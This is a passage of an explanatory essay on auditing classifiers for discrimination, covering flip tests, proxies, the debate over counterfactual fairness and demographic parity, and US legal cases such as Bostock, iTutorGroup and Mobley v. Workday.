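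Arbitrary differences in scores don't always change the decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and admissions officers saw the score from one of them, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. But the officers read the whole application and used the score as one input, whereas the bank decides by the threshold alone.

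When the score does decide the outcome, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the equally good models. Compared with single models of a similar type, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as risks from 43.0 to 27.8 percent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0 to 31.1 percent. A bank could similarly approve anyone whom at least one of its equally accurate models would approve, but it would have to accept more defaults.

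Choosing a model for fairness also changes who gets which decision. On the German Credit data, Dai and colleagues looked for a model that equalised approval rates between the sexes while losing at most 0.4 points of accuracy. That model changed the decisions of 11.6 percent of women and 3.3 percent of men, compared with 6.2 and 5.1 percent for a random model of similar accuracy. Women would mostly benefit from these changes, because the method closes the gap by approving members of the less-approved group whom the ideal classifier had rejected, though Dai and colleagues describe the result as women bearing more of the arbitrariness.

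This means that another model might have approved the woman on 48 thousand, who was two points short, without any change to her recorded sex. Sex still made the difference in the model the bank used, but the six points could be a stable pattern in the bank's data or an accident of one training run. The bank could find out by training several equally accurate models and repeating the switch on each. If men gain in all of them, the bias probably comes from the data or the method. If men gain in some and women in others, she was unlucky in the model the bank picked, and the bank could have chosen an equally accurate one that relied less on her sex.

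## What can a flip rate of zero miss?

The bank could also delete the entry for sex from its application form. Its classifier would then be attribute-blind, so its attribute-only flip rate would be zero however badly it treated women.

A developer can also get a flip rate of zero without deleting the attribute. *CAFP* (2026) describes a method that scores each person once with each value of the attribute and averages the two scores, so switching the attribute doesn't change the result. The method guarantees equal approval rates only if the attribute is independent of every other feature and the groups are the same size, which may not be true of real data.

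Without the six points for men, switching an applicant's sex flips none of the ten decisions, but the bank still approves a third of the women (2 of 6) and half of the men (2 of 4).

### When is the remaining gap discrimination?

The bank can defend the gap if income is a legitimate criterion for a loan, but it could not defend a gap based on height. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) mentions height as a criterion that might be valid for hiring firefighters but would probably just stand in for sex in hiring a chief executive.

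One check is whether a feature still predicts the outcome among women alone and among men alone. If men repay slightly more often than women, and height doesn't predict repayment within either sex, a classifier that isn't given applicants' sex would still learn to favour tall applicants, because most of them are men. Height would fail this check, while income would probably pass.

The US Federal Reserve similarly defines a proxy as a feature that predicts the outcome only through its link with a group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that under this definition the same feature could be a proxy for one prediction but not for another. Many features also both help predict the outcome and reveal group membership. For example, the length of someone's credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, suggests trimming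 the values of this feature so that it no longer identifies older people but keeps some of its predictive power.

Passing the check doesn't settle whether a lender should use a feature. Income predicts repayment within each sex, but if employers underpay women, the bank passes on the effects of that underpayment, which is why the causal switch flipped 40 percent of its decisions. Credit scores also differ between groups, but American lenders treat them as acceptable by a convention that someone could reasonably dispute.

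An auditor can also excuse a gap with a criterion the classifier never used. Goethals and colleagues invented an example in which a classifier predicts that 2 of 5 boys and 1 of 5 girls will pass, using only each pupil's IQ and which of two schools they attend. A standard method for finding the "explainable" part of a gap attributes the whole 20-point gap to the pupils' hobbies, because boys and girls have different hobbies.

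### How a classifier rebuilds the attribute

Suppose the bank's loan officers used to add 6 points for men, and the bank trains a new classifier on their old scores, leaving out the entry for sex but keeping one that shows who is a husband. Of 200 past applicants, 50 of the 100 men were husbands and none of the women were. If husbands, other men and women had similar incomes, the classifier learns to give husbands their average bonus of 6 points. It gives everyone else 2 points, the average for 50 men who received 6 and 100 women who received none. A husband therefore scores 4 points more than a woman with the same income, but the auditor can't detect this by switching the entry for sex, because the classifier doesn't have one.

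In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) trained a second classifier to predict each person's sex from the other features in the Adult census records. Given one man and one woman at random, it ranked the man as more likely to be male 94 percent of the time. Part of the reason is probably the family relationship feature, since Goethals and colleagues found the value "husband" only among men.

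Cornacchia and colleagues then removed age, race, marital status and every feature that correlated strongly with a protected attribute. With the six remaining features, which included education, occupation and weekly hours, the figure was still about 80 percent. That figure overstates how much the features revealed, because the guesses were right for about 75 percent of people and always guessing "man" would have been right for about 68 percent.

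Deleting the attribute can even widen the gap. Goethals and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether students would score above average. Girls had a higher average grade than boys (12.25 against 11.41), but more of them attended the school with lower grades, and the classifier relied on the school.

| Inputs | Boys predicted to do well | Girls predicted to do well | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
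| All features | 61.0% | 56.6% | 4.3 points |
| Sex removed | 64.6% | 53.1% | 11.5 points |
| Sex and school removed | 65.9% | 59.3% | 6.6 points |

When sex was an input, the classifier could partly make up for the school's effect. Switching only sex in that version improved the prediction for three boys and for no girls. An auditor who looked only at flips would have concluded that the classifier was slightly unfair to boys.

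### Attributes and proxies missing from the list

Even when the classifier receives the attribute, zero flips may only mean that nobody tested was close enough to the threshold, or that the auditor switched one attribute at a time. Suppose a bank adds six points for men and six for White applicants, and approves at 50. A Black woman earning 40 thousand scores 40. She would score 46 as either a Black man or a White woman, so neither switch flips her decision. As a White man she would score 52 and get the loan.

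A correlation cutoff can also miss a proxy that identifies only a few people. Say 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and five of those 100 attended a college that no other applicant attended. Attending that college identifies all five as members of the minority, but its correlation with minority membership is only 0.21. Cornacchia and colleagues, who removed features with a correlation above 0.35, would have kept this feature.

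Sharma's test looks for the range of a feature's values in which the group is most concentrated. It divides the odds of belonging to the group in that range by the odds among all applicants, which gives the strength of the evidence, B. A fixed cut-off, such as flagging any range where 95 percent of people belong to the group, would be much harder for a rare group to reach. For a group that makes up half of all applicants, it requires a B of 19, and for one that makes up 3 percent, a B of about 614. Sharma instead fixes B and calculates the cut-off from the group's share of applicants, π:

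cut-off = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B at 19, the cut-off is 95 percent for the larger group and 37 percent for the smaller one. The bank still has to choose B. The test also examines one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal a protected attribute only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, which can reveal someone's sex even when no single part of it would.

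### Altering the person until the bank says yes

Cornacchia and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't need a sex entry, because it works backwards from the decision:

1. Take a rejected woman whose sex the second classifier guesses correctly.
2. Change her other features until the first classifier approves her, and make 100 such versions.
3. Give each version to the second classifier and count how many it now guesses to be men.
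4. Do the same for rejected men, and subtract their percentage from the women's.

They call each change of guessed sex a "counterfactual flip", although the decision changes in every case by design. One method of creating the altered versions uses a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate features, and the other picks similar approved people from the data. On the Adult records, where "approval" means a prediction of high income, the gaps between women and men were as follows.

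| Classifier, trained without sex | Genetic algorithm | Real people from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary classifiers | 67 to 74 points | 76 to 79 points |
| Trained to hide sex from an adversary | 8 points | 54 points |
| Trained to limit its correlation with sex (FairC) | 39 points | 36 points |

A classifier with no errors would produce a gap about as large as the ones Cornacchia and colleagues take as evidence that the ordinary classifiers discriminate. They report that about 85 percent of the high earners in Adult are men. If an auditor replaced each person the error-free classifier rejected with a randomly chosen high earner, about 85 percent of the women's replacements and 15 percent of the men's would be of the other sex, a gap of 70 points. The test therefore mostly measures how male the approved group looks, which the approval rates already suggest.

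The adversarially trained classifier also scores 8 or 54 depending on how the auditor alters people, so the auditor can't tell from the test whether its training worked. On the German Credit data, the second classifier was right about sex in 69 percent of cases. Always guessing "man" would do as well, so those results mean little. The measure gives a slightly altered person the same weight as one with a different job, hours and education. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) proposes a second score that gives more weight to the versions closest to the original.

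### Finding the feature responsible

Goethals and colleagues' method, predictive counterfactual explanations, identifies which features lead to rejection. For each rejected person, it changes one feature at a time to a set of common values and records whether the decision changes. A feature's score is the percentage of rejected women who would be accepted if that feature were changed, minus the same percentage for rejected men.

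In the invented school, changing the school would reverse the prediction for all 4 girls and 1 of the 3 boys predicted to fail, so school scores 67 points (100% minus 33%). Hobby scores zero because the classifier ignores it.

On the Adult records, the feature with the highest score was marital status, and rejected women were much more likely than rejected men to need the value "husband". On records of young offenders in Catalonia, it was national group, an obvious stand-in for foreign status. Removing foreign status reduced the gap in favourable predictions between locals and foreigners from 17.5 to 11.9 points, and removing national group as well reduced it to 1.0, while accuracy fell from 72.4 to 70.8 percent. In the law school data, the feature was the entrance test score, and the auditor has to decide whether the test measures ability fairly.

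This seems the most useful of the tests for blind classifiers, since it points to specific features that people can debate. But it changes only one feature at a time, so it misses combinations. Its results also depend on how close each group is to the threshold. If most rejected White applicants are close to it, almost any change will help them, and the features that hold back Black applicants may not stand out.

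### Measuring sensitivity inside the classifier

Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, use gradients, which measure how much a model's output moves when each input changes slightly. They train a second model to predict the protected attribute. For each person, they then multiply every feature's effect on that model by its effect on the classifier, ignoring signs, and add up the results:

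sensitivity = Σ |effect of feature j on the predicted attribute| × |effect of feature j on the decision score|

The total is high when the features that reveal someone's sex also affect the decision. A bank could calculate it for every applicant without knowing anyone's sex, and have a person review the applications with the highest totals. An outside auditor usually couldn't calculate it, because that requires access to the classifier's internals.

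To test the measure, Maughan and colleagues trained a second version of each classifier on data that included a copy of every person with the attribute switched. They treated a person as unfairly judged if the two versions gave that person different predictions. The chance that such a person had a higher sensitivity than someone whose predictions matched was 57 to 70 percent on Adult and 75 to 79 percent on COMPAS. Guessing would give 50 percent on either dataset.

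We can learn little about blind classifiers from those results. The copies differ from the originals only in the protected attribute, so a classifier that doesn't receive it would get exact duplicates. Some disagreements may have come from the randomness of training. The measure will also flag the bank that looks only at income, since income both predicts sex and decides the loan. Maughan and colleagues accept that it can raise such false alarms.

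*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a test that tries to predict the protected attribute from explanations of the classifier's decisions. This could catch the hiring model that rewarded long hair, even though its hiring rates were nearly equal. The paper presents any prediction better than chance as proof of different treatment, even when approval rates are equal, but that claim is too strong. A bank that uses only income would fail the test, because the explanation of each decision is the applicant's income, which predicts sex better than chance.

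An audit can also go wrong when the auditor doesn't know people's real sex or race and uses guesses instead. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair between the guessed groups and unfair between the real ones. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that guessed race can hide real disparities or create false ones, because the errors in the guesses vary with geography and social class.

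### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

A causal switch works on a blind classifier because it changes income along with sex. But Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that a classifier passes this test in essentially the same cases in which it approves both groups at equal rates. If so, an auditor could compare approval rates without building a causal model.

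#### From counterfactual fairness to equal rates

If switching sex never changes a decision, the decision depends only on the background factors. If those have the same distribution among men and women, the classifier approves the same share of each. Kusner and colleagues gave conditions for this in an appendix to their original paper. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for Berkeley, assuming that no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of department and admission. Under these conditions, unequal approval rates show that a classifier is not counterfactually fair.

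The ten applicants show how the conditions can fail. If the bank approves everyone whose U, what they would earn as a man, is at least 50, no decision flips under the causal switch. But it approves 5 of the 6 women and 2 of the 4 men. Rosenblatt and Witter assume that background factors are independent of sex. Even if that is true of the whole population, it needn't be true of the people who apply to one bank.

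The result also covers only full counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that versions accepting some causal paths as fair have no simple connection to parity. For example, an auditor of Berkeley's admissions who accepts the effect of gender on choice of department may find nothing unfair, despite the gap in admission rates.

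#### From equal rates to counterfactual fairness

Rosenblatt and Witter argue in the other direction that any classifier with equal approval rates becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial change. They define each person's background factor as the original classifier's output for that person, and a new classifier returns this factor. Switching sex doesn't affect the factor, by definition, so the new classifier's output can't change.

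Silva, who co-invented counterfactual fairness, replies that this factor is a mathematical invention. Using a causal model means claiming something about what would have happened to someone, but relabelling the classifier's output does not.

Suppose men earn 50 thousand on average and women 42 thousand, and a bank approves everyone who earns at least the average for their own sex. It approves half of each group, so the rates are equal. How many decisions a causal switch would flip depends on how closely a person's income as a woman tracks the same person's income as a man. If incomes follow a bell curve, the causal flip rate is:

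| Correlation between a person's income as a man and as a woman | Decisions that flip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 100% |

The observable incomes are the same in every row, because nobody has both incomes. So equal approval rates are compatible with any flip rate from 0 to 100 percent.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model. Their theorem applies when they can build a model "of our choice". So the disagreement is more about whether a model chosen to make the classifier pass should count than about the mathematics. It shouldn't count in an audit, where the model is supposed to describe the applicants.

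Their law school experiment also shows that methods satisfying parity can rank individuals very differently. They compared Kusner and colleagues' predictor, which uses estimated knowledge, with two simple methods that rescale each group's predictions to a common distribution. All three passed a statistical test of equal predictions across groups, and the simple methods were slightly more accurate. But the knowledge predictor ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men in a very different order from the simple methods. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that a university can satisfy parity by admitting only the women who faced the fewest barriers.

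*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the claim of equivalence as an established result, despite Silva's reply.

#### Different biases, different measures

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that how the data became biased determines which group fairness measure is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. They checked this by adding each kind of bias to the Adult data, using an invented protected attribute, and building a predictor that was counterfactually fair by design.

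| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent group measure | Gap on that measure | Gap in rates of favourable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in recorded outcomes | Police record more of one race's crimes | Equal rates of favourable predictions (parity) | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
| Selection by outcome | Lab records mostly cover people who are ill or well off | Equal rates among people with the same outcome | 0.2 points | 13 points |
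| Selection by features | A bank has records only of people who chose it, partly because of their finances | Equal success rates among people with the same prediction | 0.4 points | 14 points |

In the last two settings, an auditor who checked only for parity would have rejected a fair predictor.

These results assume that the protected attribute has no real effect on the outcome, so any link between them comes from how the data arose. This may not hold for the bank. If lower pay makes women more likely to default, sex affects repayment, and the theorem can't be used to choose a measure. Anthis and Veitch also assume that no causal effects cancel exactly. This excludes the bank that compares people with their own sex's average, because its lower threshold for women exactly offsets their lower pay. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with Silva's.

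In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a student's coursework depends on ability, sex and luck. They prove that counterfactual fairness then means parity at each level of ability, which is stricter than parity overall. Suppose a college has 100 male and 100 female applicants, half of each strong and half weak. It admits 40 strong and 10 weak men, and 25 strong and 25 weak women. It has then admitted half of each sex, but 80 percent of the strong men and only 50 percent of the strong women.

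Their proof avoids Silva's unknowable correlation by changing the question slightly. It redraws the student's luck after switching her sex, so it compares her with men of the same ability in general, not with the particular man she would have been. An auditor still has to know each student's ability. Generali Lince and colleagues assume that ability is independent of sex and can be calculated exactly from coursework and sex with a known formula.

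People may well disagree about that formula. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) shows that two parties with different causal models can reach different verdicts on the same fairness criterion. If a college thinks teachers mark girls fairly and an applicant thinks teachers mark them down, the two will judge the same girl's ability differently, and may disagree about whether the college treated her like a boy of equal ability.

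## Does a flip prove disparate treatment in law?

American courts have their own version of the attribute-only switch, called the but-for test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII, the federal law that forbids employers to treat people worse "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The majority held that sex is a cause of a dismissal if the employer would have decided differently without it. To find out, a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

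A decision can have several but-for causes. When the bank that adds six points for men rejected the woman earning 45 thousand, her income and her sex were both but-for causes, so the bank can't defend the rejection by pointing to her income. Eyer (2021), in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, argues that some of the legal profession's resistance to the test comes from the mistaken belief that the protected attribute must be the only cause.

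### Which one thing to change

Two men in *Bostock* said their employers had fired them for being gay. The Court switched each man's sex and left his attraction to men unchanged. The employers would presumably have kept a woman who was attracted to men, so the switch flips the decision. The Court ruled for the men, six to three.

Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, notes that this switch changes two things, because the man was gay and the woman is heterosexual. The Court could instead have kept his orientation fixed and compared him with a gay woman, whom the same employer would also have fired. He and Mitchell Berman propose that when changing one fact forces another to change, the comparison should keep the facts that probably motivated the employer. These employers objected to gay staff, so under this rule the comparison is with the gay woman, and the decision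 doesn't flip. Krishnamurthi welcomes the outcome of *Bostock* but thinks the but-for test can't justify it. He reports Eyer's answer that orientation is a superfluous category, built from a person's sex and the sex they are attracted to. He replies that one could equally call attraction superfluous once sex and orientation are known.

With software, the result could depend on the database's design. Suppose a classifier has learned from an employer's past decisions to reject gay applicants, and an auditor switches only the entry for sex.

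| Entries in the file | Before the switch | After the switch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and partner's sex | man, male partner | woman, male partner | flips |
| Sex and orientation | man, gay | woman, gay | does not flip |

Both files describe the same man, and the auditor followed the same formula each time.

The but-for test also misses rules that burden both sexes alike. If an employer refuses to hire bisexual people, switching a bisexual man's sex produces a bisexual woman, whom the employer also refuses. Krishnamurthi thinks Title VII should cover this case and that courts could extend it by analogy with *Bostock*, but they would then be relying on more than the test. He also thinks the test counts too much as discrimination. Race is a but-for cause, for example, when an employer fires a white employee for calling a Black colleague a slur but would not have fired a Black employee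 for using the same word. Affirmative action in hiring fails the test too, since it is meant to give some minority applicants jobs they would not otherwise have got. Eyer thinks the test adds little risk, because courts have already imposed much of what its opponents fear.

### Must someone have intended it?

Eyer distinguishes disparate treatment from intentional discrimination, though courts have often conflated the two. She uses "disparate treatment" for every decision that would have come out differently but for the protected attribute, and "intentional discrimination" only for decisions in which the attribute played a conscious part. She argues that the law should forbid all disparate treatment, citing the words "because of" and a series of Supreme Court rulings from 2009 to 2020. If courts agreed, a flip in a deterministic classifier's output when only the attribute is switched would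 come close to proving disparate treatment, and no one would have to show a bad motive.

Courts have not gone so far as to treat a flip as proof of disparate treatment. According to Krishnamurthi, Eyer accepts that *Bostock* kept an intent requirement, which she reads as an intent to treat the employee differently. Krishnamurthi can't see what this requirement adds. If it means only that the employer acted voluntarily, he suspects that disparate treatment might collapse into disparate impact. Eyer complains that few judges ask the but-for question and that the rest apply a network of technical rules. She cites her earlier finding that dismissals before trial made up 86 percent of litigated outcomes in discrimination cases.

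For a classifier, the kind of switch determines whether disparate treatment and disparate impact remain separate doctrines. They remain separate under the attribute-only switch, because a bank that looks only at income may have a disparate impact on women even though the switch flips none of its decisions. The causal switch also changes income, so it flips some of that bank's decisions. If a court accepted it as the but-for test, the income rule itself would look like disparate treatment. Changing "one thing at a time" fits the attribute-only switch much better, and a court that followed those words would probably reject the causal evidence on a treatment claim.

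A flip test can also miss decisions that Title VII forbids. Since 1991, a worker has been able to win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. If the bank's points rule screened job applicants, the women who scored 30 and 42 would have lost six points for being women, but they would have fallen short as men too, so their decisions wouldn't flip. They could still argue that sex was a motivating factor, using the shift in their scores as evidence. The remedy is limited, because an employer that proves it would have rejected them regardless owes no damages and need not hire them. This route isn't available for age claims or for race claims under the older statute on contracts, where the Supreme Court requires but-for causation.

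### An input or a proxy

The dispute over intent matters least when the classifier takes sex as an input and uses it against women. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles utility that took larger pension contributions from women because women live longer on average. The average was accurate, but the utility had charged each woman more because she was a woman. In 1991, the Court ruled against a battery maker that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead. The company said it wanted to protect their children, but the Court held that a good motive doesn't make an openly sex-based rule neutral. A hiring classifier that adds six points for men looks much like those policies, even if the points come from accurate statistics.

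Using a proxy for a protected attribute is generally disparate treatment only if the intent is to discriminate. In a 1979 case, the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans first claim on civil service jobs, though nearly all veterans were men, because the state had adopted it in spite of its effect on women and not because of it. That was a constitutional case, but courts approach disparate treatment claims under the statutes in a similar way, and the revised federal credit rule also makes intent decisive for proxies.

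| How sex enters the decision | Attribute-only switch | Usual claim in American employment law | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier receives it and uses it | can flip decisions | disparate treatment | the job requires one sex |
| Someone chose a proxy in order to exclude women | no flips | disparate treatment, with proof of purpose | a legitimate reason for the choice |
| Training found a proxy on its own | no flips | disparate impact | the criterion is job-related and necessary |

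The first defence is narrow. It covers cases such as casting an actress and is never available for race. An employer also can't defend against a disparate treatment claim by arguing that the practice was a business necessity, though it can use that argument against a disparate impact claim. Credit law has its own exceptions. For example, a lender's statistically validated scoring system may use age as long as it doesn't count old age against an applicant, so a flip on age that favours a 70-year-old isn't necessarily illegal.

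A switched name in a CV doesn't fit neatly into any one row of the table. The name is a proxy for race, but an employer has no obvious legitimate reason to care whether an applicant is called Emily or Lakisha. If the decision reliably changes with the name, a court could reasonably infer that it depends on race. The inference is weaker if the model came from a vendor and nobody at the employer knew about the pattern.

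### Taking a flip to court

A job applicant has already run this test on an employer. According to a complaint by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal employment discrimination laws, a woman over 55 applied to tutor for iTutorGroup in 2020 and was immediately rejected. The next day she sent the same application with a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC alleged that the software rejected women from the age of 55 and men from 60. The case was unusually clear for an auditor because applications included a birth date and the software allegedly applied a fixed cut-off. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on what the pair of applications proved.

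The woman earning 45 thousand would find it harder to sue the bank. American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and the bank could truthfully tell her that her income was too low. To run the switch, she would need her file as the classifier received it and the version of the classifier that processed it. She could normally get these only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other. Her lawyers would also want the other applicants' records. The bank approved a man earning 46 thousand and rejected a woman earning 48 thousand, and a jury may find a comparison of two real people more convincing than a file with one word changed.

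The bank could reply in several ways:

- A loan officer made the decision, and the score was only advice. Her lawyers would then have to show how often officers departed from the score.
- The expert tested a later version of the classifier. This is a serious objection if the bank kept no copy of the old one.
- The answer varies from run to run. This objection has no force against a points rule, but it could defeat a single flip from a language model.
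- Men repay more reliably on average. This is the utility's argument about life expectancy, and it should fail for the same reason.
- Nobody meant to discriminate. This reply is weak if the classifier uses her recorded sex and much stronger if it uses a proxy.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

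If she sued on behalf of other women, the flips would also determine who had lost a loan, here two of the four women the bank rejected.

### Mobley v. Workday

A plaintiff may have little of this evidence, as a closely watched American case shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a company that sells hiring software, in February 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them, and that one application he sent at 12:55 a.m. was rejected within the hour. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men.

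Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed. When the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, it noted gaps in his account of whether he had disclosed his protected traits to Workday, according to the law firm Proskauer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intent claims in his amended complaint in July 2024 without letting him try again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed because the number and timing of the rejections, together with his allegations about biased training data, made it plausible that the software was screening out his applications for something other than his qualifications.

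Lin also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. At the hearing she had raised a hypothetical vendor whose software screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The vendor knows this, but the employers that buy the software don't. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would succeed only if the employer knew. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was. Switching the college on each CV would flip the decisions whether or not the vendor knew, so proving its intent would take evidence about the vendor itself.

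More than 15,000 people have since joined the case's age-discrimination claim, which Lin provisionally allowed to go ahead as a group action in May 2025. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks at job qualifications, not protected traits. If that is true, switching only the protected attribute would produce no flips, but that wouldn't rule out discrimination through proxies.

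The plaintiffs asked for class-action status on September 14, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contain no ages. Workday adds that applicants report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

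A switch test could supply some of the missing evidence. An expert can change the graduation year on a CV and score it again without knowing the applicant's age, but would need the software as it ran at the time. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each employer chooses whether to use them and how to configure them, so the expert might have to repeat the test for every employer. The expert would also have to choose a college to replace Morehouse, and a less selective one would change the applicant's apparent ability along with his apparent race.

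### A right to query the model

A 2026 proposal would let people run such tests without suing. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that telling a rejected applicant the reasons for a decision doesn't let her check whether it was right. He proposes "counterfactual interrogation", which would work as follows:

1. Someone who receives an adverse decision with material involvement by an algorithm asks for access within 30 days.
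2. The organisation opens a test version of the same model that judged her.
3. She submits up to 50 altered versions of her file and sees the scores, but not the model's internals.
4. She has grounds for appeal if a change that shouldn't matter turns a rejection into an acceptance, or moves her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. Smaller shifts count if she is near the threshold, as do three or more changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination.
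5. The organisation then has to justify the difference. It doesn't have to reverse the decision automatically.

In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. Changing her name instead raises it to 0.58, which is still too low. The employer would have to explain both increases. It might answer that a 2011 graduate with jobs from the 1990s is an odd candidate whose score means little, so it would help Maria to change the dates of her jobs too.

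The limit of 50 queries is meant to stop people from mapping the model's boundaries and gaming it. That is plenty for a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, but far too few for a borderline applicant judged by a language model that answers only yes or no. She could easily mistake noise for discrimination. Three random shifts all go the same way one time in four. Organisations also have an incentive to cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one. Stewart compares this to fraud in car emissions tests and suggests unannounced inspections.

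Stewart's case for the right draws on 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries. Among those with a result, people who obtained at least partial evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this pattern almost certainly reflects which cases get that far, and he doesn't claim that access causes success. His definitions also exaggerate the contrast. In borderline cases, he counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also a sign of a strong case. The fairness argument doesn't depend on these figures, because a person who can't test a decision can't show that it was wrong.

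### What audit laws measure

The best-known audit law in the United States doesn't ask for flips. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit by an independent auditor. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

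If the bank's points rule screened job applicants, it would select 33 percent of the women and 75 percent of the men, an impact ratio of 0.44. Removing the six points for men would raise the ratio only to 0.67, even though switching an applicant's sex would then change no decision. Flips can also occur when the ratio is 1. The invented loan program used race to decide two thirds of cases but approved every race equally often, so its ratio would be 1.

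The law sets no minimum ratio, and its audits don't cover age or disability, both of which are at issue in *Mobley*. Stewart adds that an applicant can't use a population-wide figure to contest her own rejection. Mills reports that civil penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 faulted the city's enforcement.

### The retreat from disparate impact

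In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The changes at the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission followed. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued a memo on whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, read the memo as a sign that the administration will no longer bring these claims. They note that a later administration can overrule it. The memo also doesn't repeal the statute, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue.

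Federal agencies can demand records that private applicants rarely see, and they now have reason to use that power mainly to look for disparate treatment. A flip on a recorded attribute is strong evidence of disparate treatment, but most lenders and employers keep protected attributes out of their classifiers, so these systems seldom produce such evidence. If a classifier learns a proxy that nobody intended, federal agencies are unlikely to act, and the applicant has to bring the case herself.

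Kim and Eisler think disparate-impact law is better suited to software than to people. Plaintiffs must identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. In 2011, the Supreme Court stopped a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women at Wal-Mart, partly because thousands of managers had each used their own judgement. An algorithm applies one procedure to everyone, and an expert can rerun it with altered inputs or try a less harmful alternative. In the 2025 *Mobley* ruling, Lin described Workday's software as a "unified policy". Workday disputes this in its November filings, stressing how many products and settings the case involves.

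Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful suits on missing information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm judged them, and they can't see how others fared. Kim and Eisler want employers, lenders and landlords to report outcomes by group, and regulators to have the right to audit aggregate results. They also want courts to let testers send in invented applications and sue over the results, as testers in housing cases have been able to since 1982. This last proposal is the closest to a switch test, and it could reveal disparate treatment as well as disparate impact. But it may need more legal change than they suggest, because the 1982 ruling concerned a tester whom a landlord had lied to about vacant flats. A company that rejects an invented applicant has not obviously lied to anyone or denied anyone a job.

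### Direct discrimination in Britain and the EU

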